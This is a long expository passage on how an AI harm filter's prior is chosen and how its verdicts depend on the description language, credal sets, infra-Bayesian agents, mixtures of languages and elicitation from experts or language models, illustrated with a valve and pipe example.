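Dilation also occurs outside puzzles about switches. The 1997 paper *Divisive conditioning* reports that it appears in some robust Bayesian models as the amount of data grows without limit. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen contrast dilation with theorems in which different priors converge, and cite Seidenfeld and coauthors' observation that the short run often matters more than the limit. The short run matters more for a filter because it has to rule on each action with the data it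 has.

### A set that never learns

The opposite problem arises when designers try to assume nothing. Suppose the prior of H may be anything from 0 to 1, and H predicts more high readings on the pipe's gauge than S does, so the readings can distinguish them. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of H by the same factor under every prior. However small that factor, some prior in the set starts with odds high enough to cancel it. The posterior of H therefore still runs from 0 to 1 after any number of readings, which philosophers call belief inertia, and the filter blocks the valve forever.

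This did not trouble Walley, who regarded a completely open set as a trivial model of complete ignorance and wrote that "one cannot expect such models to be very useful in practical problems". A nearly open set still allows learning. If S is true, each gauge reading favours it by about 0.10 bits on average. When the prior of H is capped at 0.99, the highest posterior average falls to the threshold of 0.05 after about 103 readings. With a cap of 0.999999, it takes about 230. Designers can therefore allow priors of H very close to 1 with a moderate delay, provided that the cap stays below 1.

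Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that a completely open set is never the right response to a lack of evidence, partly because it rules out learning. Another remedy is to change the update rule so that it removes priors that gave the data a very low probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet made this fully precise. One possible version would drop every prior that gave the readings less than a thousandth of the probability that the best prior gave them. With this filter, a decision rule that started from a completely open set would permit the valve after about 135 readings.

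Neither remedy helps with the original version of H, because it fits the data exactly as well as S, so the filter never drops a prior. The posterior of H still ranges from 0.015 to 0.333 across languages A and B.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

In the credal sets so far, each prior spreads its weight over complete theories, so a hazard that no theory describes still gets no weight. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses partial descriptions of the world as hypotheses instead. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* on nLab, an online mathematics wiki, describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for cases where the truth may lie outside the agent's list of models. Each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set over outcomes rather than a single distribution, and it holds as long as the world stays within those sets.

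In one of Kosoy's examples, a city has to set its traffic lights. Residents take a fixed average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how they will divide those trips between the beach and the cinema. The hypothesis specifies the average and leaves the split open. It can be true even if no model on the list explains why people went to the beach on a particular day. Similarly, a partial theory of the pipe could describe how the metal behaves under pressure and leave the state of its outer surface open.

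The agent evaluates each action by the worst outcome distribution that a hypothesis allows. Researchers measure its success by regret:

regret after T rounds = T × V − the agent's expected total reward

V is the reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew which hypothesis was true, but not what the world would do within the limits that hypothesis sets. This is a weaker standard than the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) because, in a known family of problems, regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of each episode. An agent with low regret by the weaker standard still does well when the world isn't hostile. If several hypotheses are true, its average reward approaches or exceeds what the most favourable of them guarantees.

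Kosoy proved in 2024 that, for a class of problems with linear constraints, regret can grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider class, including tasks with several steps and a finite number of states. There they improved the regret bound from one proportional to T^(2/3) to one proportional to √T. Their algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation.

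*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one special case, in which actions and outcomes each range over a ball and the constraints are linear. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound proportional to T to the power ⅔, which the AI model GPT-6 Astra then improved to the square root of T. Slightly more general problems turned out to be NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless P equals NP. One of these problems replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. In another, learning the hypothesis is hard even though choosing the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known.

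These results weaken the realizability assumption but don't remove it, because the true hypothesis must still belong to a known class. They also rely on a kind of exploration that a safety filter is meant to prevent. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm is pessimistic about what the world will do within a hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It chooses the action whose guaranteed reward could be highest given what it has seen so far, and corrects its estimate if the outcome is worse. In the valve example, it might open the valve to find out what happens. Low regret over many rounds is a useful guarantee when each round starts afresh, as it does in these problems, but the damage from a burst pipe would carry over into later rounds.

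Infra-Bayesianism also has an update rule that deals with dilation. Ordinary updating discards the branch of events that didn't happen. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the value that the agent's plan would have had there, as a fixed amount added to the value of the branch that did. In the example with the switches, suppose the action gains 3 if it is harmless and loses 2 if it is harmful, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.6. The agent plans to act whatever the lamp shows, and the lamp lights up. Before the final rescaling, the value of acting is

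½ × (3 − 5q) + ½ × (3 − 5 × (1 − q)) = 0.5

The first term applies when the lamp is lit and the second when it is dark. The unknown q cancels out, so acting is still worth 0.5 in the worst case, as before. Holding back leaves only the second term, which can be as low as −1, so the agent keeps to its plan.

### An experiment with a trapped arm

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first working agent of this kind for simple problems without lasting states. The agent stores a finite number of distributions, each with a scale factor and a fixed added value, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. With only one distribution, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

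In one test, the agent chose between two arms of a slot machine. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. By design, it would have done so even if the first arm had paid better for a long time, because the hypothesis allowed the machine to change as soon as the agent switched. The result is less impressive because the Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

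A second test resembles the valve more closely. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was better, but not to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior for both. The table shows the results for the Bayesian agent that always chose the action with the highest expected value.

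| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A badly wrong prior was disastrous for the Bayesian agent, and Thompson sampling hardly helped, leaving its catastrophe rate at 64.5 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster without needing a prior on the question the Bayesian agent got wrong. In mostly safe worlds, however, its caution made its median regret about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's, which is consistent with taking the worse arm in 99 of 100 pulls.

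The experiment shows what happens when a prior is wrong by a factor of almost 10,000 in the odds, or about 13 bits. A much smaller correction would have been enough. The regret figures imply that the trap went off on about 1 per cent of pulls. At that rate, an agent that knows which arm pays out more often should avoid that arm once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.1 would therefore probably have been about as safe. Designers may still easily be wrong by 13 bits, since languages B and C differ by 11 bits in the weight they give H relative to S.

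Aryal and colleagues also point out that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that they have tested the agent only on small sets of hypotheses.

### Programs that stop predicting

A simplicity prior over all programs already contains a kind of credal set. Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure.

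One common interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes treating it as ignorance instead. The semimeasure then represents the set of all distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Suppose the mixture gives harm a probability of 0.03 and no harm 0.90. The missing 0.07 could belong to either, so the probability of harm ranges from 0.03 to 0.10. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the action if it uses the upper value. If the filter instead rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, as Solomonoff suggested, harm gets 0.032 and the filter permits the action.

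Wyeth and Hutter calculate the worst expected value over this set with the Choquet integral. If all rewards are zero or more and zero is possible, the result equals the standard value that the theoretical agent AIXI maximises, because the worst continuation of an interrupted history is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. Under some conditions, this pessimistic value is also easier to approximate by computer than the value under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter caution that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

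The designers don't have to choose this credal set, but it still depends on the description language. A language that gives short descriptions to programs that stop early leaves more probability missing, which makes the set wider.

### Who chooses the set?

Someone who can't defend a precise prior may find it just as hard to defend the precise boundary of a set of priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a regress, since the same doubt could lead to sets of sets, and answers that a model should be only as complicated as its use requires. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem recovers a unique set from preferences an agent already has, so it doesn't stop the regress for the designers of a filter, who are still deciding what those preferences should be.

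The verdict of a worst-case rule depends on the most extreme prior in the set, so it is very sensitive to where the designers draw the set's boundary. Suppose they start from language A and admit every language in which each description length differs from its length in A by at most c bits. With c at 0.9, the highest posterior average for the valve is 0.047 and the filter permits the action. With c at 1, it is 0.054 and the filter blocks the action, though nothing about the pipe favours either value of c.

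One advantage of a set over a single prior is that adding priors can never lower the set's highest harm estimate, whereas changing a single prior can raise or lower the estimate. Designers who are unsure which priors to include can therefore choose the larger set, knowing that the only drawback is more blocked actions, though an untested action may stay blocked permanently.

Partial hypotheses must also be written in a description language. One example is the hypothesis that harm is rare inside the tested range and that anything may happen beyond it. It is short, and it is true whatever the pipe is made of. But its worst case for the wider opening is certain harm, and no observation inside the range counts against it. If the filter splits all its weight between this hypothesis and S, it blocks the wider opening whenever this hypothesis gets more than 0.049. Under a simplicity prior, the filter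 therefore permits the wider opening only if S is at least 4.3 bits shorter than this almost empty hypothesis.

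## Can one language be better than another?

A credal set spares designers from choosing a single language, but the filter then follows whichever language in the set gives the highest estimate of risk. If there were a principled reason to prefer some languages, designers could leave the others out. Such a reason might come from the machines that define the languages.

### Machines that imitate each other

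Some universal machines look rigged, and *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an example. Suppose a string s records the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program for s is almost certainly about a million bits long. A rigged machine prints s when its input is the single digit 0. When the input starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would, so it is still universal. But it gives s a probability above one half, instead of roughly 2 to the power −1,000,000.

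The rigged machine needs only one extra bit to run the ordinary machine's programs, but the ordinary machine needs a copy of s, about a million bits, to run the rigged machine's programs. Müller argues that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, so a machine should get more weight if other machines often end up imitating it by chance.

He measures this with a random walk. Once a universal machine has read one bit, it acts as a new machine on the rest of its input, and the walk moves to that new machine. At least one of the two possible bits leads to another universal machine. If both do, the walk picks one by coin toss. If the walk eventually visited each machine a fixed share of the time, those shares would form a stationary distribution. Averaging over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give every string a probability that didn't depend on the choice of machine.

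No such distribution exists. Müller proves this with an endless series of universal machines. The first machine reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. If the bits are all 0, the machine turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. The product of all these chances is about 0.29, so a walk that reaches the first machine has at least about a 29 per cent chance of never returning to it. The probability that the walk is at any particular machine therefore shrinks to zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

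Some smaller collections of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine resets to one chosen machine whenever a chosen string appears in its input. With a reset string of two bits, the chosen machine gets at least a quarter of the total weight, so the distribution depends heavily on which machine is chosen.

There is also no single best collection. Suppose a collection has a stationary distribution and we rename its outputs, for example by swapping every 0 and 1. The renamed machines imitate each other exactly as before, so they also have a stationary distribution, but it gives the same weights to different strings. In Müller's example, the same box of gas gets two different complexities if one physicist records the particles' positions first and another records their velocities first.

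Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own construction, and he argues that the conclusion extends to all others without proving it. The argument is persuasive because it repeats Goodman's point about green and grue. Renaming "holds" as "bursts" for openings beyond the tested range turns a theory like S into one like H. We can't determine which name is right using a criterion that considers only machines, but we might still do so using facts about pipes.

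### Short compilers

A less ambitious approach is to require that short programs can translate between a language and a reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter, for example, propose requiring a short interpreter on an agreed machine. This excludes the machine that favours the million-bit string, because its interpreter would have to contain the string.

This test works only if the favoured item is long. Suppose someone rigs language A in the same way, so that the single digit 0 stands for H and every old description gets a 1 in front. H now takes 1 bit and S takes 11, so H has 1,024 times the weight of S and all four rules block the wider opening. Translating from A into the rigged language takes 1 bit, and translating back should take little more than the 16 bits that describe H in A. Ordinary interpreters are hundreds of bits long, so a limit that allows them would also allow the rigged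 language. Müller's weights, where they exist, are no safer, because they allow the rigged language up to twice the weight of A.

Even one-bit compilers in each direction allow S to become one bit longer and H one bit shorter, which is enough to reverse the α rule's permission in language A. The result therefore depends on which reference machine the designers pick. Picking the most natural one would be circular, because the reference machine was supposed to define "natural".

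### Knowledge before data

The filter can be given facts about pipes before any data from the plant. Rathmanner and Hutter advise putting existing knowledge in front of the data in this way. The filter then treats the plant's log as a continuation of that knowledge, and the posterior from conditioning on the knowledge becomes the prior for the valve.

Suppose an archive describes similar pipes in other plants, where valves opened past the same mark. S implies that such pipes burst one time in ten, and H implies half the time. Each pipe that held favours S by 0.85 bits, and each that burst favours H by 2.3 bits, whatever the language. If the archive describes four pipes and all held, S gains 3.4 bits and the α rule at 0.05 permits the wider opening in languages A, B and C. If all four burst, H gains 9.3 bits and the rule blocks the opening in all three languages.

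The languages' odds of H are still as far apart as before, with B and C differing by 11 bits, but the archive has moved them all to the same side of the cut-off. If two languages differed by 800 bits, it might take hundreds of bits of evidence about H to do the same, and most of what people know has nothing to do with H.

The archive helps only if the theories connect this pipe to the others. Another version of H might make the same predictions as S for every other pipe and predict a burst only for this one. That version fits the whole archive as well as S does, and the number of bits needed to state the exception depends on the language.

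### Mixing languages

Designers could also give weights to many languages and average their priors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, published in August 2026, studies the extreme case, in which a hyperprior assigns a weight to every universal machine:

prior of x = sum over machines of (weight of the machine) × (probability of x under that machine's prior)

Bayes' rule then updates the weights of the machines as well.

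The paper applies this to datasets of separate sequences, which could be logs from many plants. If the data come from one machine's distribution, the mixture's total loss exceeds that machine's by less than

−log₂(weight of the machine)

With a weight of 1/1,000, the excess is less than 10 bits, whether there are ten logs or ten million, so the average excess per log shrinks to zero as the number of logs grows. The main benefit of mixing is that if a designer gives the right language too little weight, predictions get worse by only a limited amount.

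The paper's other main theorem, which is less encouraging, is that mixing over all universal machines yields exactly the same class of priors as choosing one machine. In one direction, each machine's prior is a weighted average of all the theories, so an average of these priors is also a weighted average of all the theories, and some single machine produces it.

Conversely, the prior of any universal machine already contains every mixture over machines as one of its theories, with some small weight. If we remove a share δ smaller than this weight and rescale the remainder, we get the prior of another universal machine. The original prior is therefore a mixture that gives at least 1 − δ to that machine and spreads the rest over all the others.

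Even Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is thus a mixture of all languages. Saying that a filter mixes every language rules out nothing unless we also specify the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* acknowledges that its method depends on the choice of hyperprior, just as Solomonoff's depends on the choice of machine.

The valve example shows this with only three languages. Suppose languages A, B and C each have weight one third, and S and H are the only theories. The posterior of H is the average of 1/65, 1/3 and 1/4,097, or about 0.116, so all four rules block the wider opening. Mixing also makes the condition in the α rule's safety theorem easier to meet. If H is true and δ is 0.1, α has to be below 0.0116, compared with 0.000024 for language C alone.

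But in a mixture, other languages can outweigh B. In an equal mixture of B and five languages like C, the posterior of H is 0.056, so the α rule at 0.05 blocks the opening. Adding a sixth language like C lowers the posterior to 0.048, and the rule permits the opening. A credal set would avoid this problem.

Routine data can shift the weights in the same direction. Suppose each of the three languages started with many other theories, which the plant's data have since refuted. Bayes' rule then gives the most weight to the language that gave the most weight to the surviving theories, S and H. That is language C, which has no word for bursts but has the shortest description of routine operation. Its weight rises from 33 to 74 per cent, while B's falls to 7 per cent. The posterior of H is then 0.026 instead of 0.116, so the α rule at 0.05 permits the opening, even though the data contain no evidence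 about bursts.

### Human concepts as the language

Bengio proposes that an AI describe known theories briefly by citing them, and he bases a safety argument on this. If the AI reads the scientific literature, its designers could check that it considers every published theory, and it would then miss only theories that humans also miss. It would predict any harm that a person could predict from a published theory that fits the data. The AI would also use the same posterior to choose actions and to check them, so a theory missing from the check would not inform its plans either.

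This argument ensures that the AI considers a theory, but the theory may still have too little weight to influence the filter. The α rule's plausible set contains at most 1/α theories, because the lowest-ranked of n theories has at most 1/n of their total weight. Suppose an encyclopedia has a million entries, each with a 20-bit citation. The plausible set could include all of them only if α were one in a million or smaller. With α at 0.05, it can include at most twenty theories, counting the harmless ones.

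A new hazard gets less weight than a known one. Suppose the plant switches to a cleaning fluid that slowly weakens the pipe through a reaction nobody has described. If the reaction combines two known ones, two citations and a short link between them might describe it in a little over 40 bits. The theory describing it would then have less than a millionth of the weight of a theory with a single citation, so only a very small α would admit it. If the reaction takes 200 bits to spell out, even an α of 10⁻¹⁴ would exclude it. Bengio's argument allows for this, since humans have missed the reaction too. But a human engineer might be wary of the new fluid without having any theory about it.

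A false theory is as easy to cite as a true one. It may have a shorter description, because an efficient code gives its shortest strings to the entries people use most. A claim that people cite a thousand times as often as another would get a string about 10 bits shorter, and therefore a thousand times the weight. Bengio expects the data to eliminate false theories, which should work for conspiracy theories that contradict what people observe. But data from the tested range do not contradict a popular rumour that valves of this make explode when opened past the mark.

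Such a rumour would only make the filter too cautious. False reassurance is more dangerous. Suppose a much-cited manual claims that these pipes never burst, and language A gives this claim an unused 8-bit string. S still takes 10 bits and H still takes 16, but the posterior of H falls from 1/65 to 1/321, so the α rule at 0.01 now permits the opening it blocked before.

### Natural-language statements in LawZero's predictor

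LawZero's 2026 design separates what people have claimed from what is true. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, which claimed on its web page in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The training data record only that the society made this claim. The predictor has to estimate the probability of a separate statement, that the claim is true. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements enter the data as facts.

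When a question involves a recorded claim, the statements the Explainer proposes must include one that the claim is true, so a warning in an old maintenance report would at least come up when the system considers that report. The records also include the source and date, so the predictor can learn which sources are reliable. This should reduce the influence of popular falsehoods, because many people repeating a rumour is weak evidence if they all heard it from the same source. But there are no measurements beyond the tested range to check the rumour about exploding valves, so its probability still depends on the prior and on how far the predictor trusts the sources.

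The prior over causal models favours short descriptions, and Bengio and colleagues require it to be broad and neutral. They call a prior neutral if a theory's weight reflects how well it explains the data, not what would happen if the system released its predictions. They define a formal test that rearranges future events while preserving their prior probability and checks that the predictions don't change. The exact posterior passes this test under any prior. The test keeps the causal models fixed, so it never compares S with H and gives the designers no reason to prefer language A, B or C.

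The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × M

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and M is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot can cause the harm only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

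The theorem counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the filter raises the odds of harm too much. Those odds are calculated from the exact posterior, so the calculation misses any hazard that the posterior underestimates. This can happen without coordination, because a single low weight lowers every estimate that depends on it.

Opening the valve multiplies the odds of harm by about 430 in language B, 15 in language A and 1.2 in language C. If the designers set the limit at a tenfold increase, the filter blocks the action in A and B and permits it in C. A predictor that matched C's posterior exactly would not count as dangerous for permitting the action, even if H were true. The theorems do not rule out such missed hazards, and Bengio and colleagues also set aside the possibility that someone designs the prior to cause harm.

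An advantage of natural language is that engineers can read and correct it. They could list the failures they worry about and compare the length of each description with that of its harmless rival. With only two theories and α at 0.05, a hazard's description can be at most 4.2 bits longer than its rival's and still affect the verdict. H exceeds this limit in Language C, so the engineers could add a short word for bursting. They would be relying on their own judgement of how plausible a burst is, which they could not have got from any property of the language.

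## Getting a prior from experts and from trained models

Engineers who correct a filter's list of hazards also have to turn their judgement into numbers. Statisticians call this prior elicitation, and most of what they know about it comes from interviewing people. Designers can now put the same questions to a language model, or use whatever prior results from training a neural network.

### Asking an engineer

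Few people can draw a probability distribution on request, so interviewers ask for a few quantiles. For example, an engineer might give the three pressures below which she thinks a pipe has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of bursting. The interviewer fits a distribution to these values and shows her what it implies, so that she can revise her answers.

The Sheffield protocol, by Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, adapts this to groups. Each expert first answers alone. A facilitator then leads a discussion, and the group agrees on a single distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them. The reasons are recorded in writing.

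Roger Cooke's method, the Classical Model, weights experts by their performance on a test instead of asking them to agree. The experts also answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes the two scores that determine each expert's weight. The calibration score measures how well the stated percentages match the outcomes, and the information score is higher for narrower ranges. With ten questions, about one true value should fall outside an expert's range from 5 to 95 per cent. If six or more do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about once in 6,800 tests.

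Such tests matter because many experts fail them. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Averaging the experts' middle estimates, the usual shortcut, typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. In a stricter test, which set the weights on about 80 per cent of the questions and scored the result on the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration was slightly worse. Cooke is not a neutral judge of his own method, but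 the data are public.

Averaging the experts' median estimates gave a poor answer to one of the calibration questions. The organisers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The median estimates averaged 533, while the median of the experts' combined distribution was close to 200.

For the valve, Cooke's weights have the same limit as the data, because calibration questions can only cover things that somebody has measured. Suppose one engineer believes theory S, under which the wider opening is safe, and another believes theory H, under which the pipe bursts. If they agree about the tested range, questions about that range give neither of them more weight. Questions about similar pipes in other plants would be more useful. The test can also show whether an engineer is generally overconfident, which matters when the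 answer may exclude a hazard.

That habit can be very strong. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time, and when they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 per cent of the time. In the units used for description lengths, odds of a million to one are 20 bits, but being right 90 per cent of the time justifies only about 3. Specialists can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers each predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges included it.

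### Asking about outcomes instead of theories

An engineer may have no opinion about the weight of theory H but a good idea of how often pipes burst. *elicito* (2025), a software paper, distinguishes structural elicitation methods, which ask about a model's parameters, from predictive ones, which ask about outcomes and work backwards to a prior. Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, automate the predictive approach by searching for the prior that makes a model's predictions match the outcomes the expert considers plausible. Predictive methods have another advantage, according to the survey *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021). Experts asked about parameters one at a time seldom consider how the parameters depend on each other, but their judgements about outcomes reflect this dependence indirectly.

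Suppose the interviewer asks how many of 100 pipes like this one would burst at the wider opening, and the engineer says five. With only S and H on the list, an average of 5 per cent gives H a weight of about 0.055, as in the first valve calculation. This procedure needs no description language, but the interviewer can also use it to check one. Languages A, B and C from the earlier examples imply about 15, 301 and 1 bursts per 1,000 pipes. An engineer who knows such pipes may immediately reject one or two of these figures, although she could not say whether H should take 13 bits or 20.

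For a filter that uses the posterior average, the inferred weight of H doesn't change the verdict on the valve, because the filter only returns the engineer's 5 per cent. The weight becomes useful when H also bears on other actions. For the α rule, a single answer may not be enough, because it fixes only the total weight of all theories that predict a burst. The rule's verdict also depends on how that weight is divided among them, as it did when H had sixteen variants. A small change in the engineer's answer can also change the verdict. With only S and H and a cut-off of 0.05, the rule blocks opening the valve if she says five bursts and permits it if she says four.

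### The car that would not start

People's answers also depend on how the possibilities are described. The classic demonstration is *Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein. A fault tree is a diagram that groups the ways a system can fail into branches. The researchers drew one for a car that fails to start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. They asked students to estimate how many of every 100 failures each branch caused.

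Other students saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three of the six branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have grown to include them. In Slovic and colleagues' figures, it grew far too little.

| Group | Branches removed | "All other problems" should be | They said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
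| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, but they still missed almost 60 per cent of what the researchers had removed. Most of the missing share went to the branches that remained. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This is worse for a filter, because leaving a hazard off the list then lowers the estimate of total harm as well as hiding one of its causes. Conversely, presenting one branch as two raised its perceived importance.

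The pruning shifted the students' odds by about 2.4 bits in the first row of the table and the mechanics' odds by about 1.5 bits. With language A and a cut-off of 0.01, a shift of 0.63 bits against H is enough to change the α rule's decision from block to permit.

### An equal share for every branch

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They call the starting point the ignorance prior. They also argue that the more obvious explanation, that people forget causes they don't see, can't fully explain the effect.

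*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes the experiments. In one, members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom elicit probabilities professionally, divided 100 per cent among five ranges for the number of members the society would have in five years. Half of them saw "more than 1,000" as a single range and gave it a median probability of 12 per cent. The other half saw it split into four ranges, and their median total for the four was 27 per cent.

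Knowledge of the subject reduces the effect. Business students estimated the probability that a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below. For the Jakarta index, about which they knew practically nothing, the median estimate was 25 per cent when one of four ranges covered this outcome and 75 per cent when three did, exactly as if each range were equally likely. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25 and 50 per cent.

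Another experiment tested the explanation based on forgetting. A category such as "schools other than Wharton" seemed more probable when obvious candidates like Harvard and Stanford each had their own branch, but not when they were only named inside the single category.

The wording of a question can also affect which possibilities people consider. In an experiment by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, students gave a median probability of 30 per cent that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, but 15 per cent that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, and the second suggests seven. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans. They found most of the effects on probability judgements again, but weaker, and found no consistent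 effect on a choice between two bets. The effect of wording on stated probabilities is therefore better established than its effect on decisions. But when a filter compares stated probabilities with a threshold, wording that changes those probabilities can also change what the filter blocks.

A simple formula shows how this could affect the valve example. Suppose an engineer believes the probability of a burst is 1 per cent, but the answer she gives is a weighted average, three-quarters her belief and one-quarter the equal share. These weights would produce the decision analysts' 12 and 27 per cent.

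| Possibilities on the form | Her answer for a burst | Verdict at C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| holds; bursts | 13% | block |
| holds; bursts at a weld; bursts at a bend; bursts from corrosion | 20% | block |
| bursts; nine ranges of flow through an intact pipe | 3% | permit |

Whoever designs the form can get either verdict without changing what anyone believes about the pipe. An engineer who knows such pipes well would probably be less influenced by the form's design, but a cautious filter matters most for actions that nobody knows well.

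Splitting a hazard into several versions can therefore raise the total weight that people give it, while lowering the chance that any one version passes the α rule's cut-off. Designers can't count on these two errors cancelling out.

Asking experts for ranges instead of single probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lower and upper probabilities also depend on the list, so a credal set built from interviews would inherit the bias. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models answers as a mixture of evidence and equal shares, much like the formula above, and derives a correction that reduced the effect in preliminary tests. Such a correction can't add a hazard that nobody listed. To make omissions less likely, designers could have two teams write lists independently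 and combine them.

### Asking a language model

A language model is trained on far more text about pipes than any engineer has read, and it can produce an answer in seconds. In *LLM-BI*, Huang (2025) used one to translate plain-English beliefs into priors, and the results hardly differed from those based on hand-written priors. But the test included 100 data points, which would have outweighed small differences between priors anyway, and there is no such data for the valve beyond the tested range.

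In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler and Hellton (2025) asked three language models for priors on heart disease risk and the strength of concrete. The moderately informative priors were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data.

The most careful test so far is Zou and Liu's *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026). They asked language models from Anthropic and Google how strongly each feature of a dataset affects an outcome, used the answers as the centre of a prior, and measured how well the resulting statistical model predicted new cases. To test on data the language models could not have memorised, they included 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, after the models' training had ended. When the statistical model was fitted to 20 sales, the prior from Google's model reduced prediction error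 by 10 per cent compared with an uninformative prior and by 5.8 per cent compared with the best standard method. At 100 sales, the advantage over the best standard method had disappeared.

They then used a selection rule, fixed in advance, to find 18 more problems. The elicited priors clearly helped on six, by 1.7 to 7.4 per cent, and hurt on four, by 8.8 to 57 per cent. All these comparisons were with standard statistical priors, so they don't show how the models compare with human experts.

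Three of Zou and Liu's other tests were about physics and economics, and one concerned the pressure drop along a pipe. The prompt described the setting but not the formula. The model got the direction of every relevant effect right and gave irrelevant variables no effect, but it often got the size of effects wrong. This is a problem for a filter, because a model can correctly predict that pipes burst more easily at higher pressure and still be unable to estimate whether H's weight should be 0.3 or 0.003.

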